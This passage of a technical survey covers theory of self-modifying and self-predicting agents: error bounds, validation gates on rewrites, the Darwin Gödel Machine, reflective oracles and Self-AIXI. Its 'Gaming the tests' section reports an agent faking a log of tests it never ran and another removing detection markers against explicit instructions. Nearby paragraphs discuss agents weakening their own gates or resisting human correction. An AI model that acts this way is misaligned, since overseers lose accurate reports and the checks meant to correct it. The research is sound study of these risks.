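A Gödel machine avoids bad rewrites by accepting only those it can prove beneficial. Real agents have to accept rewrites without proof, and some will be mistakes. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues keep the same model of self-modification, including modification-independence, and work out how much value a slightly imperfect agent can lose. Small errors in the agent's goals or beliefs cause a limited loss that does not grow as it runs, but small errors in its choices can eventually make it lose all value, because those choices include its next policy.

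### Four kinds of imperfection

An ε-optimiser may choose a suboptimal action, but only one whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best available:

$$Q\big(h_{<t}\,\pi(h_{<t})\big)\ \ge\ \sup_{\pi'}Q\big(h_{<t}\,\pi'(h_{<t})\big)-\epsilon$$

An action here includes the choice of the next policy, so $Q$ counts whatever that policy goes on to do.

The other three agents choose perfectly by their own standards, but each has a slight error in its utility function, beliefs or discount factor. An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most $\epsilon$ on any history. An ε-ignorant agent assigns any set of possible next percepts a probability within $\epsilon$ of the correct one. An impatient agent uses a discount factor $\gamma$ that is smaller than the correct factor $\gamma^*$, so it cares too little about the future.

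The table gives the most that each agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | $\min\left(\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong utility | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | about 1.65 |
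| Wrong discounting | about $(2\gamma^{*k}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, where $k=-1/\log_2\gamma$ | about 8.5 out of a possible 20, if $\gamma^*=0.95$ |

The factor of 2 for wrong utility arises because a misaligned agent can overrate a bad option and underrate a good one. Suppose one action scores 1 per step and another scores 0.98, but the agent believes that both score 0.99. It may take the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per step, or 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total.

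Errors in belief do more harm because they accumulate within a single forecast. If each predicted percept can be off by 1%, a forecast of $n$ steps can be off by up to $1-0.99^n$, which is about 10% for ten steps and 39% for fifty. Discounting limits the harm because the agent gives little weight to distant steps, which it predicts worst.

An impatient agent may give up larger later rewards for a smaller early one. Suppose it can either score 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or score nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.95, the options are worth 6.0 and 14.0.

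### Why only errors of choice compound

Suppose that the policy in place at step $t$ will lose $\delta$ from then on. Discounted to step 1, this loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An ε-optimiser may accept any plan whose discounted loss is at most $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the permitted loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. It is roughly 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent could still have gained.

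Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does this. One action scores 1, the other scores 0, and the agent replaces its policy at every step. Its policies choose the good action for the first 66 steps and the bad action at every step after that. Discounted to step 1, the total loss is $0.9^{66}\times10$, or about 0.0096, so this path is within the permitted error.

Errors of knowledge don't compound in this way because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards. By Theorem 16, its successors do as well as it would have done, judged by its original utility function and beliefs. At step 67 a misaligned agent is still pursuing the same slightly wrong goal, and it can lose 0.2 with or without the ability to rewrite itself.

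The growth in the first case depends on successors that are not ε-optimisers. If every policy in the chain were an ε-optimiser when it took over, the loss could never exceed $\epsilon$, by definition. An agent that cannot rewrite itself could also play well for 66 steps and then badly, because a policy can depend on how much time has passed. Tětek and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a fixed agent remains an ε-optimiser throughout. That is reasonable if the agent makes every decision with the same procedure and the procedure's errors are always small, but self-modification is a special danger because it can replace the procedure.

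### Assumptions behind the worst case

The agent in the example makes the most harmful errors that the definition allows. A real agent's errors would presumably be less consistently harmful, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimiser will do this badly. They suspect that more realistic models of error would show a similar long-run decline, but they have not proved it. For wrong utility, they examined random errors and found a simple environment in which the agent still loses 0.05 on average, a quarter of the worst-case loss. They give no such calculation for errors of choice.

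Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. Someone who really discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step has lost at most 0.01 by using this agent. But designers might include a discount factor only because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and still care about step 67 as much as step 1. Weaker discounting slows the decline. With a factor of 0.99, the permitted loss reaches its maximum, now 100, only at step 918.

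The bound is also an average over percepts, so an agent can do much worse after an unlikely percept. Suppose the first percept is an alarm with probability 1 in 1,000. If a successor acts perfectly unless the alarm occurs, but scores nothing from then on if it does, the alarm leads to a loss of 9 as measured from step 1. The average loss is 0.009, so an ε-optimiser may choose that successor at its first step.

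Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody corrects it. One of their inequalities suggests a simple correction, which is to restore the original policy. If that policy is still an ε-optimiser in the situation the agent has reached, restoring it loses at most $\epsilon$ and may gain far more. People who kept a backup could therefore stop the decline, if the agent let them use it. It is less clear that an agent could protect itself by knowing that it makes mistakes, because it would use the same unreliable reasoning to decide how cautious to be.

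### Rewrites chosen on limited data

Checking each successor before it takes over would also prevent the decline. But without proofs, the check has to rely on a finite number of examples, and a successor may do well on those without being better in general. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this happens. Its agent learns to classify examples and can change the set of rules from which it picks its classifier.

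The important property of a set of rules is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the agent divides points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 2 changes sign at most twice, so the agent can label any three points in every possible way, but no set of four. With degree 9, it can do this for any ten points. If such an agent has only ten examples, it will fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

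Suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility on the examples it has. Each step may look like an improvement, but together the steps can leave the agent with a set of rules far too large for its data. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the collection of all rules that the agent could ever make available by rewriting itself. They call a collection learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal rule in it with high probability, whatever the source of the examples. They prove that the agent's collection is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

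Limiting the rules available at any one time isn't enough. An agent could consider only one rule at each step, a class with VC dimension 0, and still reach every possible rule by rewriting itself.

The proof applies a classical theorem to the whole collection, so the main contribution is identifying what has to stay bounded. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn, but they assume that its utility includes a bonus for greater capacity. An agent that cared only about fitting its examples would have no reason to raise the degree once it fitted them all. But with ten examples, it might already have reached degree 9 by then, which is too high to generalise reliably.

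The proposed remedy places two conditions on rewrites. The agent must stay within a limited collection of rules fixed in advance, and it accepts a rewrite only if the error on a separate validation set falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ bounds the difference between validation error and true error, and $\tau$ is the improvement required. If $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.03 and $\tau$ is 0.01, validation error must fall by at least 0.07. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 0.03 below its validation error and the new version's is 0.03 above, which still leaves a true improvement of 0.01. An agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 and can at best reach 0.10 will therefore make at most 20 rewrites.

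The agent can reuse the same validation set for all of them, as long as it chose the collection and the thresholds before seeing that set. But the set may have to be very large. Leaving out constant factors, a VC dimension of 100 and an $\varepsilon_V$ of 0.03 require about 110,000 examples for 95% confidence.

Some rewrites do not enlarge the collection of rules the agent can find. Switching to another optimisation method, for example, changes only how the agent searches for a rule. A rewrite can also do harm by reducing what the agent can store. Rules of the form "is this whole number at least $k$?" have VC dimension 1 and are easy to learn, but an agent that cuts its memory to a fixed number of states cannot store every possible $k$.

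Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise well with far more capacity than these guarantees allow, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee but does not necessarily perform worse. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, which is unlikely if the agent's own actions affect what it sees.

The gates also have to remain in force when the agent rewrites itself. They block changes that would raise its utility, so an agent able to weaken them may have a reason to do so. Designers could enforce the gates from outside the agent, or require every change to the gates to preserve the same limit, but then something has to enforce that requirement. Wang and colleagues do not claim to solve this regress.

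A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), extends the concern to correction by humans. An agent might rewrite its learning rule so that task rewards still change its behaviour but human feedback has less and less effect. It could keep passing the same behavioural tests while becoming harder to correct. The danger is plausible, but the capacity theorem gives it little support, because an agent that ignores feedback may be using a very small set of rules.

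### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the best-known experiment that uses tests in place of proofs, a coding agent edits its own program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Even an extra testing tool might confuse an agent whose language model works badly with it. Their system keeps the language model fixed and rewrites the code around it, including the agent's tools and workflow.

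The system began with one agent, which could run commands and edit files. At each iteration, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent examined the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, the system scored it on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive.

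A new agent could be kept without outscoring its parent. A Gödel machine would never adopt a version it expected to be worse, but here a weak version might contain a feature that proved useful several generations later. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications and one that always built on its latest version instead of keeping an archive. A single SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

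Picking the best of 80 agents somewhat exaggerates the improvement. If 80 equally good agents each had an independent 45% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the best would score about 53% by luck. But such luck could not explain a rise from 20% to 50%. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, also reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the improvements carried over to other language models. A version selected only on Python tasks got better at other programming languages too.

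It is harder to tell whether the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that they did, because modifying an agent is itself a coding task. In later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent with a higher benchmark score can have less potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore ranks agents by the scores of their descendants. For example, an agent that scores 35% but whose descendants average 47% is better to build on than one that scores 40% but whose descendants average 33%. Wang and colleagues report that their system outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks.

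The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its method of choosing parents, but some related systems have relaxed this limit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems whose procedure for making modifications is itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

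### Gaming the tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes falsified its own evidence. Sakana AI describes a case in which the agent wrote a fake log showing that it had passed a set of tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and it continued as if its changes had passed. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in which an agent programs what it will observe, except that here the agent was misled by the log it had faked.

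The developers then tried to fix the problem through self-modification. They added markers to the agent's records that let a scoring function detect invented tool use, and asked the system to improve its score. Many of the resulting agents contained real improvements, but one achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The developers caught this because they had a record of every change to the code.

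The second case is more relevant to the theory because the rewrite raised the measured score by disabling the measurement. A larger validation set would not have helped, since the agent would have scored perfectly on that too. Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agent cannot interfere with how the validation error is calculated.

### When to adopt a tested rewrite

An accurate score can still mislead if it comes only from the tasks that a rewrite was meant to fix, because the rewrite may break others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition that takes both effects into account. A harness is the collection of prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Let $J$ be an agent's expected reward over the tasks that users give it, and let $Z$ be the current agent's failure rate. If $A$ is the current agent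 and $\tilde A$ the rewritten one, then

$$J(\tilde A)-J(A)\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,D$$

where $L$ is the part of the overall gain that comes from previously failed tasks, and $D$ is the average size of the change on previously successful ones. If $L$ is at least $\lambda$ and $D$ is at most $\delta$, the rewrite is an improvement whenever $\lambda>(1-Z)\delta$.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a rewrite raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.2. The gain in overall reward from those tasks is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the average reward on the other tasks falls by at most 0.1, the loss from them is at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the overall reward rises by at least 0.02. If it could fall by 0.15, the possible loss is 0.09, which exceeds the gain, and the condition fails.

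In practice the agent must estimate these quantities from tests, so Cai and colleagues add a margin for error. If each of the three estimates may be off by 0.01, the guaranteed gain in the first example falls from 0.02 to about 0.003. If each may be off by 0.02, the rule rejects the rewrite.

When the rule accepts a series of rewrites, their guaranteed gains add up, even if later rewrites depend on earlier ones. If the chances of a testing error at each step add up to no more than 5%, the series delivers the total guaranteed gain with probability at least 95%. The opposite can happen to Tětek and colleagues' ε-optimiser; the difference is that here every successor has to pass a new test. The guarantee holds only if the distribution of tasks stays the same and the testers collect fresh reference data after each rewrite.

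The rule stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, with a reward of 1 for each success. Even a rewrite that fixed every failure would contribute only 0.1. If the rule allows an average change of 0.1 on the other tasks, it has to reserve 0.09 for possible losses, leaving at most 0.01, so a total testing error of 0.02 makes approval impossible. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of reserving the maximum allowed, removes this ceiling, but the remaining gains still get smaller and harder to detect. Cai and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on the number of test runs needed, which, for a fixed failure rate, at least doubles when the distance to a perfect score is halved.

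Their experiment on a data-science benchmark shows how cautious such tests can be. Three methods of generating rewrites produced 96 candidates each. The target was a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on the others. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet this target, but only two of the 288 passed validation. One rejected candidate had an estimated contribution of 0.146, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038, slightly below the required 0.05. Further runs on the audit tasks supported an overall gain of at least 0.056.

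However, these percentages are weak evidence of how many good rewrites the tests rejected, because many candidates that met the target may not have been improvements. Under Cai and colleagues' condition, a candidate that barely met the target would be guaranteed to be an improvement only if the original agent failed more than 90% of its tasks.

A guarantee about average reward also does not rule out rare disasters. Each validation in the experiment used 48 tasks. If a rewritten agent fails badly on one task in 1,000, as Tětek and colleagues' definition allows, a random sample of 48 tasks has about a 95% chance of including none that it fails badly.

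## Agents that predict their own actions

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent knows which policy it will follow at every later step, so it can look up what it will do. An embedded agent has to predict its own behaviour the way it predicts anything else in the world. This is harder than predicting the weather because the agent can learn the prediction and then act differently.

### A program that does the opposite

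No program can correctly predict the output of every other program. For any proposed predictor, there is a short program $T$ that contains a copy of its own text, runs the predictor on that text, and outputs $\alpha$ if the prediction is $\beta$ and $\beta$ otherwise, so the prediction is wrong. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no program can decide which programs halt.

An agent can behave like $T$ without being perverse. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins differ. That player's best move is the opposite of whatever the other player predicts.

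Predicting exact probabilities does not help. If $T$ could learn that it would output $\alpha$ with probability 0.7, it could output $\beta$ instead. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the contradiction by answering only yes-or-no questions and sometimes answering them at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a general definition. An oracle here is an imaginary device that any program can consult. Programs can also toss coins, so each has some probability $\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)$ of outputting $\alpha$ on input $x$ when it has access to the oracle $O$. A program can ask whether this probability is above a threshold $p$. The oracle is reflective if, for every program and input, there are numbers $q_\alpha\ge\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid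 x)$ that add up to 1 over the possible outputs and satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{yes})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q_\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q_\alpha\\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } p=q_\alpha\end{cases}$$

If $T$ always produces an output, $q_\alpha$ is the probability of $\alpha$. The oracle must then answer correctly except when the threshold equals that probability.

Now let $T$ ask whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability above 1/2, and output $\beta$ if the answer is yes and $\alpha$ if it is no. If the oracle said yes 30% of the time, $T$ would output $\alpha$ 70% of the time, and the oracle would have to say yes every time. If it always said yes, $T$ would never output $\alpha$, and the oracle would have to say no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to say yes half the time. $T$ then outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the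 oracle may answer at random. If $T$ used a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would say yes 20% of the time.

A program can still learn a lot about itself by asking the oracle about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions are enough to determine $q_\alpha$ to within 1/1,024. But the program can never determine $q_\alpha$ exactly, which $T$ would have to do to defeat the oracle.

The oracle must also handle programs that run forever. If a program outputs $\alpha$ with probability 0.3, $\beta$ with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs however it likes, so $q_\alpha$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Martin and colleagues interpreted this kind of missing probability as AIXI's chance of death. If a reflective oracle completes an agent's beliefs in this way, no probability is missing, so the agent would need an explicit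 model of its own death.

No computer can act as a reflective oracle. However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate one with a series of guesses that converge to the right answers, although the program can never compute how close its guesses are.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent can only come to believe hypotheses to which it gave some probability at the start. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer used the term "grain of truth" for the condition that an agent gives positive prior probability to what is actually the case. In a game, this includes the strategies of the other players, who are choosing their best replies to their own beliefs about the agent. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

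Small sets of strategies are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One small set contains the strategies that cooperate until a given round and defect from then on, but switch to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. If a player is nearly certain that the other will first defect in round 10, the best reply may be to start defecting in round 9, which is also a strategy in the set.

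Suitable large sets of strategies are harder to find. The set of all strategies is uncountable, so it usually has no useful prior. The set of computable strategies leaves out the best replies, just as AIXI lies outside the set of computable environments it considers. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form a suitable set. This set contains every computable strategy and a best reply to every reasonable prior over the set. An agent can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions, and the oracle can answer at random if they are equal. In matching pennies, this lets both players correctly predict that each will play heads half the time.

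The result extends to games unknown to the players. Each player uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acting optimally for that environment for a while, and then drawing again. In any computable game, the probability that each player plays close to a best reply approaches 1, even if the players did not know at first that the others existed.

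All of this requires everyone to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players but sensible for an agent predicting itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

A correct prediction can also lead to a bad choice, because of what it implies about the actions the agent will not take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its environment. If $A$ is the bill it takes and $U$ is the money it ends up with, it searches for proofs of sentences of the form

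$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The sentence with $x=5$ and $y=0$ is true if it is provable. If the agent found a proof of it, the agent would take the $5 and end up with $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent's theory can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

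The proof contains no mistake. Since the agent does not take the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in ordinary logic. But the agent needed to know whether it would have got nothing by taking the $10, and that is false. Any method of choosing that relies on conditionals about rejected actions has to distinguish these two claims, and ordinary logic does not.

### Self-AIXI

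AIXI avoids self-prediction by planning its best action at every future step and assuming that it will carry out the plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that plans only its next action and predicts the actions it will take after that. The design follows game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search through possible futures and train a network to predict what the search will choose.

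Self-AIXI has a belief $\xi$ about its environment and a self-model $\zeta$, which is a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}a)$$

A policy's weight $\omega$ rises when it predicts the agent's action well. Suppose two policies start with equal weight and give an action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The agent then expects to take that action with probability 0.55. If it does, the first policy's weight rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the same choice comes up again, the agent expects to take that action with probability of about 0.77.

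Self-AIXI scores each available action assuming that $\zeta$ will choose all later actions, then takes the highest-scoring one. This action scores at least as high as $\zeta$'s own choice would on average. Once the action is part of the history, $\zeta$ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, so the next scores are based on slightly better future actions. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

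They also claim that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. Their proof has three steps. First, $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions. Second, as a result, the agent's best action is eventually hardly better than what $\zeta$ would have chosen. Third, a policy that no single change of action can improve is close to optimal. The first and third steps each need an assumption that the paper does not justify.

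The first step requires a grain of truth, meaning that Self-AIXI's own policy must be in the mixture. Catt and colleagues suggest simply adding it. But this would change $\zeta$, which would change the scores and therefore the policy, so the added policy must match the policy that results. The last step requires a condition they call "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly the agent's predicted policy can perform after an action the agent does not normally take.

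### An agent that does not trust itself to swim

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. His example, which he credits to a commenter called Diffractor, is an agent that wants to move to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose the agent scores 0.5 per step for staying put, 1 per step on the other island, and 0 forever if it drowns. The jump itself scores 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying is then worth 5, and jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent expects to swim with probability 0.5 after a jump, it values jumping at 4.5 and stays where it is. Once in the water it would certainly swim, because swimming would be worth 10 and drowning 0, but it never jumps and so never sees itself swim.

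Catt and colleagues' condition rules out this case. The agent's predicted policy is worth 4 less than the best plan while the agent is on the island, and 5 less once it is in the water. The second shortfall is 1.25 times the first, but the condition allows at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times. The ratio is always at least $1/\gamma$ when an agent keeps refusing to start on the best plan because it doubts its later choices, so a proof that relies on a smaller ratio excludes agents with such doubts. In practice, an agent that often sees itself make sensible choices might come to favour policies in which it also swims, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

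AIXI would jump straight away, but trusting its own plans can cause problems too. Wyeth gives the example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans as AIXI does keeps going back into those rooms, because it always plans to behave properly this time. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from its history that it behaves badly there. Wyeth thinks agents may face an unavoidable trade-off between trusting their plans and noticing when they cannot carry them out.

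Wyeth and colleagues also found an error in how Catt and colleagues calculate the scores. The published formula weights each policy by the evidence available before the current action, although that action is also evidence about which policy the agent follows. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a bold policy, which jumps with probability 0.8 and then swims, and a timid one, which jumps with probability 0.2 and then sinks. The published formula values jumping at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. But jumping is evidence for the bold policy and raises its weight to 0.8, so the corrected formula gives 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the agent leaves the island.

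### Repairing the proof

Reflective oracles supply the missing grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues prove that when $\zeta$ covers all the policies a program can carry out using a given reflective oracle, a version of Self-AIXI that breaks ties at random is one of those policies. They do not address the other condition.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove this problem by making the agent explore. With a small probability $\tau$, their version of Self-AIXI picks an action at random. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent on the island jumps with probability at least 0.05 at each step and then swims with probability 0.95. An agent that often faces such crossings will see that it usually swims, and will start to jump on purpose.

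To prove this in general, Kim and Lee split the agent's shortfall from the optimum into the loss from its present action and the loss that comes later. Repeating the split for $L$ steps leaves a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$, where the best possible value is 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the remainder is below 1% after 44 steps. Exploration ensures that the agent's predictions become accurate along every course of action of length $L$, so the agent ends up within a margin of the optimum that depends on $\tau$. Its own policy must still be in the mixture, so the repair relies on reflective oracles as well.

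This guarantee could take an extremely long time to have any effect. In the island example, some three-action sequences might have a probability of only 1 in 8,000, so the agent's predictions of its usual behaviour have to be very accurate before the proof implies much about unusual behaviour. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve, so an agent that has drowned meets the standard because no action would improve its outcome. The exploring agent sinks on about one jump in 20, and an agent that explores for ever will eventually take any fatal action that remains available.

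Kim and Lee's main proposal is a different agent, AIQI, which has no explicit model of its environment or its policy. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, picks the action with the highest prediction, and explores at random. This still involves self-prediction, because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does next. The true pattern of rewards under AIQI's own policy must therefore be among the hypotheses it considers. AIQI can also go wrong if it learns from another agent's behaviour. Given the history of an agent that always sinks after jumping into water, AIQI would learn that jumping leads to drowning, whereas AIXI would use the same history to learn about the water and decide for itself whether to swim.

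Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, still rely on the original convergence claim to argue that a version of Self-AIXI would seek power for its own sake, because it prefers to keep many options open. Their argument therefore has the same gap as the proof of that claim. Their agent's formula also includes the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI was meant to do without.

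### One belief about the whole universe

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and its environment start out independent. Meulemans and colleagues replace them with a single belief about universes that include the agent. If $w_i$ is the weight of the universe $\nu_i$, the belief $\rho$ gives two kinds of prediction:

$$\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t})\,\nu_i(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

$$\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=w_i(h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu_i(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

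The first line is the self-model and the second is the environment model. Both models use the same weights, and an action raises the weight of every universe in which the agent was likely to take it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent's actions therefore affect what it believes about its environment.

Suppose two delivery robots must each choose between a tunnel and a bridge without seeing the other's choice. The tunnel scores 1 for a robot that enters alone and 0 if both enter. The bridge always scores 0.4. One robot thinks they probably came from the same factory, and it considers two universes equally likely. In one, each robot picks the tunnel with probability 0.8, and in the other, with probability 0.2. Before choosing, it gives the other robot a probability of 0.5 of taking the tunnel. If it ignored its own choice as evidence, it would expect a score of 0.5 from the tunnel and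 choose that route. But if it chose the tunnel, the probability of the first universe would rise to 0.8, and the probability that the other robot also chose the tunnel would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The tunnel's expected score is then only 0.32, so the robot takes the bridge.

When two robots have a common origin, one robot's choice is evidence of what the other will choose, even though it has no effect on the other. An agent that chooses based on such evidence follows evidential decision theory, which can lead copies of an agent to cooperate where standard game theory rules cooperation out. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents can also become similar by independently reaching the same solution to a task.

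Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple universes produces such links automatically. If each robot's program takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated programs add about 200 bits to the description of a universe, while two copies of the same program add little more than 100. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it to some degree. This expectation is reasonable in a world full of copies, but it could mislead an unusual agent.

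Wyeth argues that, with reflective oracles, it matters surprisingly little whether an agent starts with one belief or two. Each kind of belief gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so enough experience can overcome the difference. For example, an agent with separate beliefs can learn, as a fact about its environment, that other robots tend to do what it does. But the starting point can still decide a choice that the agent faces only once, as it does at the tunnel.

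### What the joint belief leaves unsolved

A joint belief can bring back the five-and-ten problem in a milder form. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is working normally, in which case it takes the $10 with probability 0.0001. Otherwise it has a fault that makes it choose at random and lose whatever money it picks up. If it took the $10, it would be about 98% sure that it was faulty, so it values the $10 bill at about 20 cents and takes the $5, as it had predicted. If random exploration raises the probability of taking the $10 during normal working to 0.05, the probability of a fault given that choice falls to about 9%. The bill is then worth about $9.10, and the agent takes it.

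Wyeth notes that with a reflective oracle, the agent assigns every finite history a nonzero probability, so it never divides by zero. He leaves open how the agent behaves when learning brings an action's probability very close to zero, as might happen if the agent read its own source code.

The joint belief also needs a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter study what happens without one, in an agent they call joint AIXI. It applies AIXI's universal mixture of programs to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, but its own behaviour is too complex for any program in the mixture to generate. They consider a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the full sequence of percepts goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it treats actions as inputs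 and does not predict them.

The failure depends on the mixture's predictions adding up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to always add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that cause the failure, since they chose the worst possible ones for their proof. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by using reflective oracles, which let the agent's hypotheses include its own policy. But the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how it would treat a rewrite that made it more intelligent.

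Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see their agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents, because a language model trained on long records of behaviour also predicts actions and percepts with a single system. Developers usually use this predictor only as a starting point for the policy, which they then train on rewards it has already received. Meulemans and colleagues propose that the agent keep using its predictions to anticipate how it and others will act. A real network has no oracle to make those predictions consistent, so their theorems do not show how accurate its self-model would be.

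## Causal diagrams of the incentive to control reward

An agent can forge its reward only if its actions can affect that reward by some route other than doing its task. The delusion box was one such route, and Ring and Orseau had to calculate from particular probabilities whether an agent would use it. A causal influence diagram represents such routes by showing which variables can affect which, but not how strongly. That information is often enough to prove that an agent has no reason to influence its reward function or its sensors.

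### How to read a diagram

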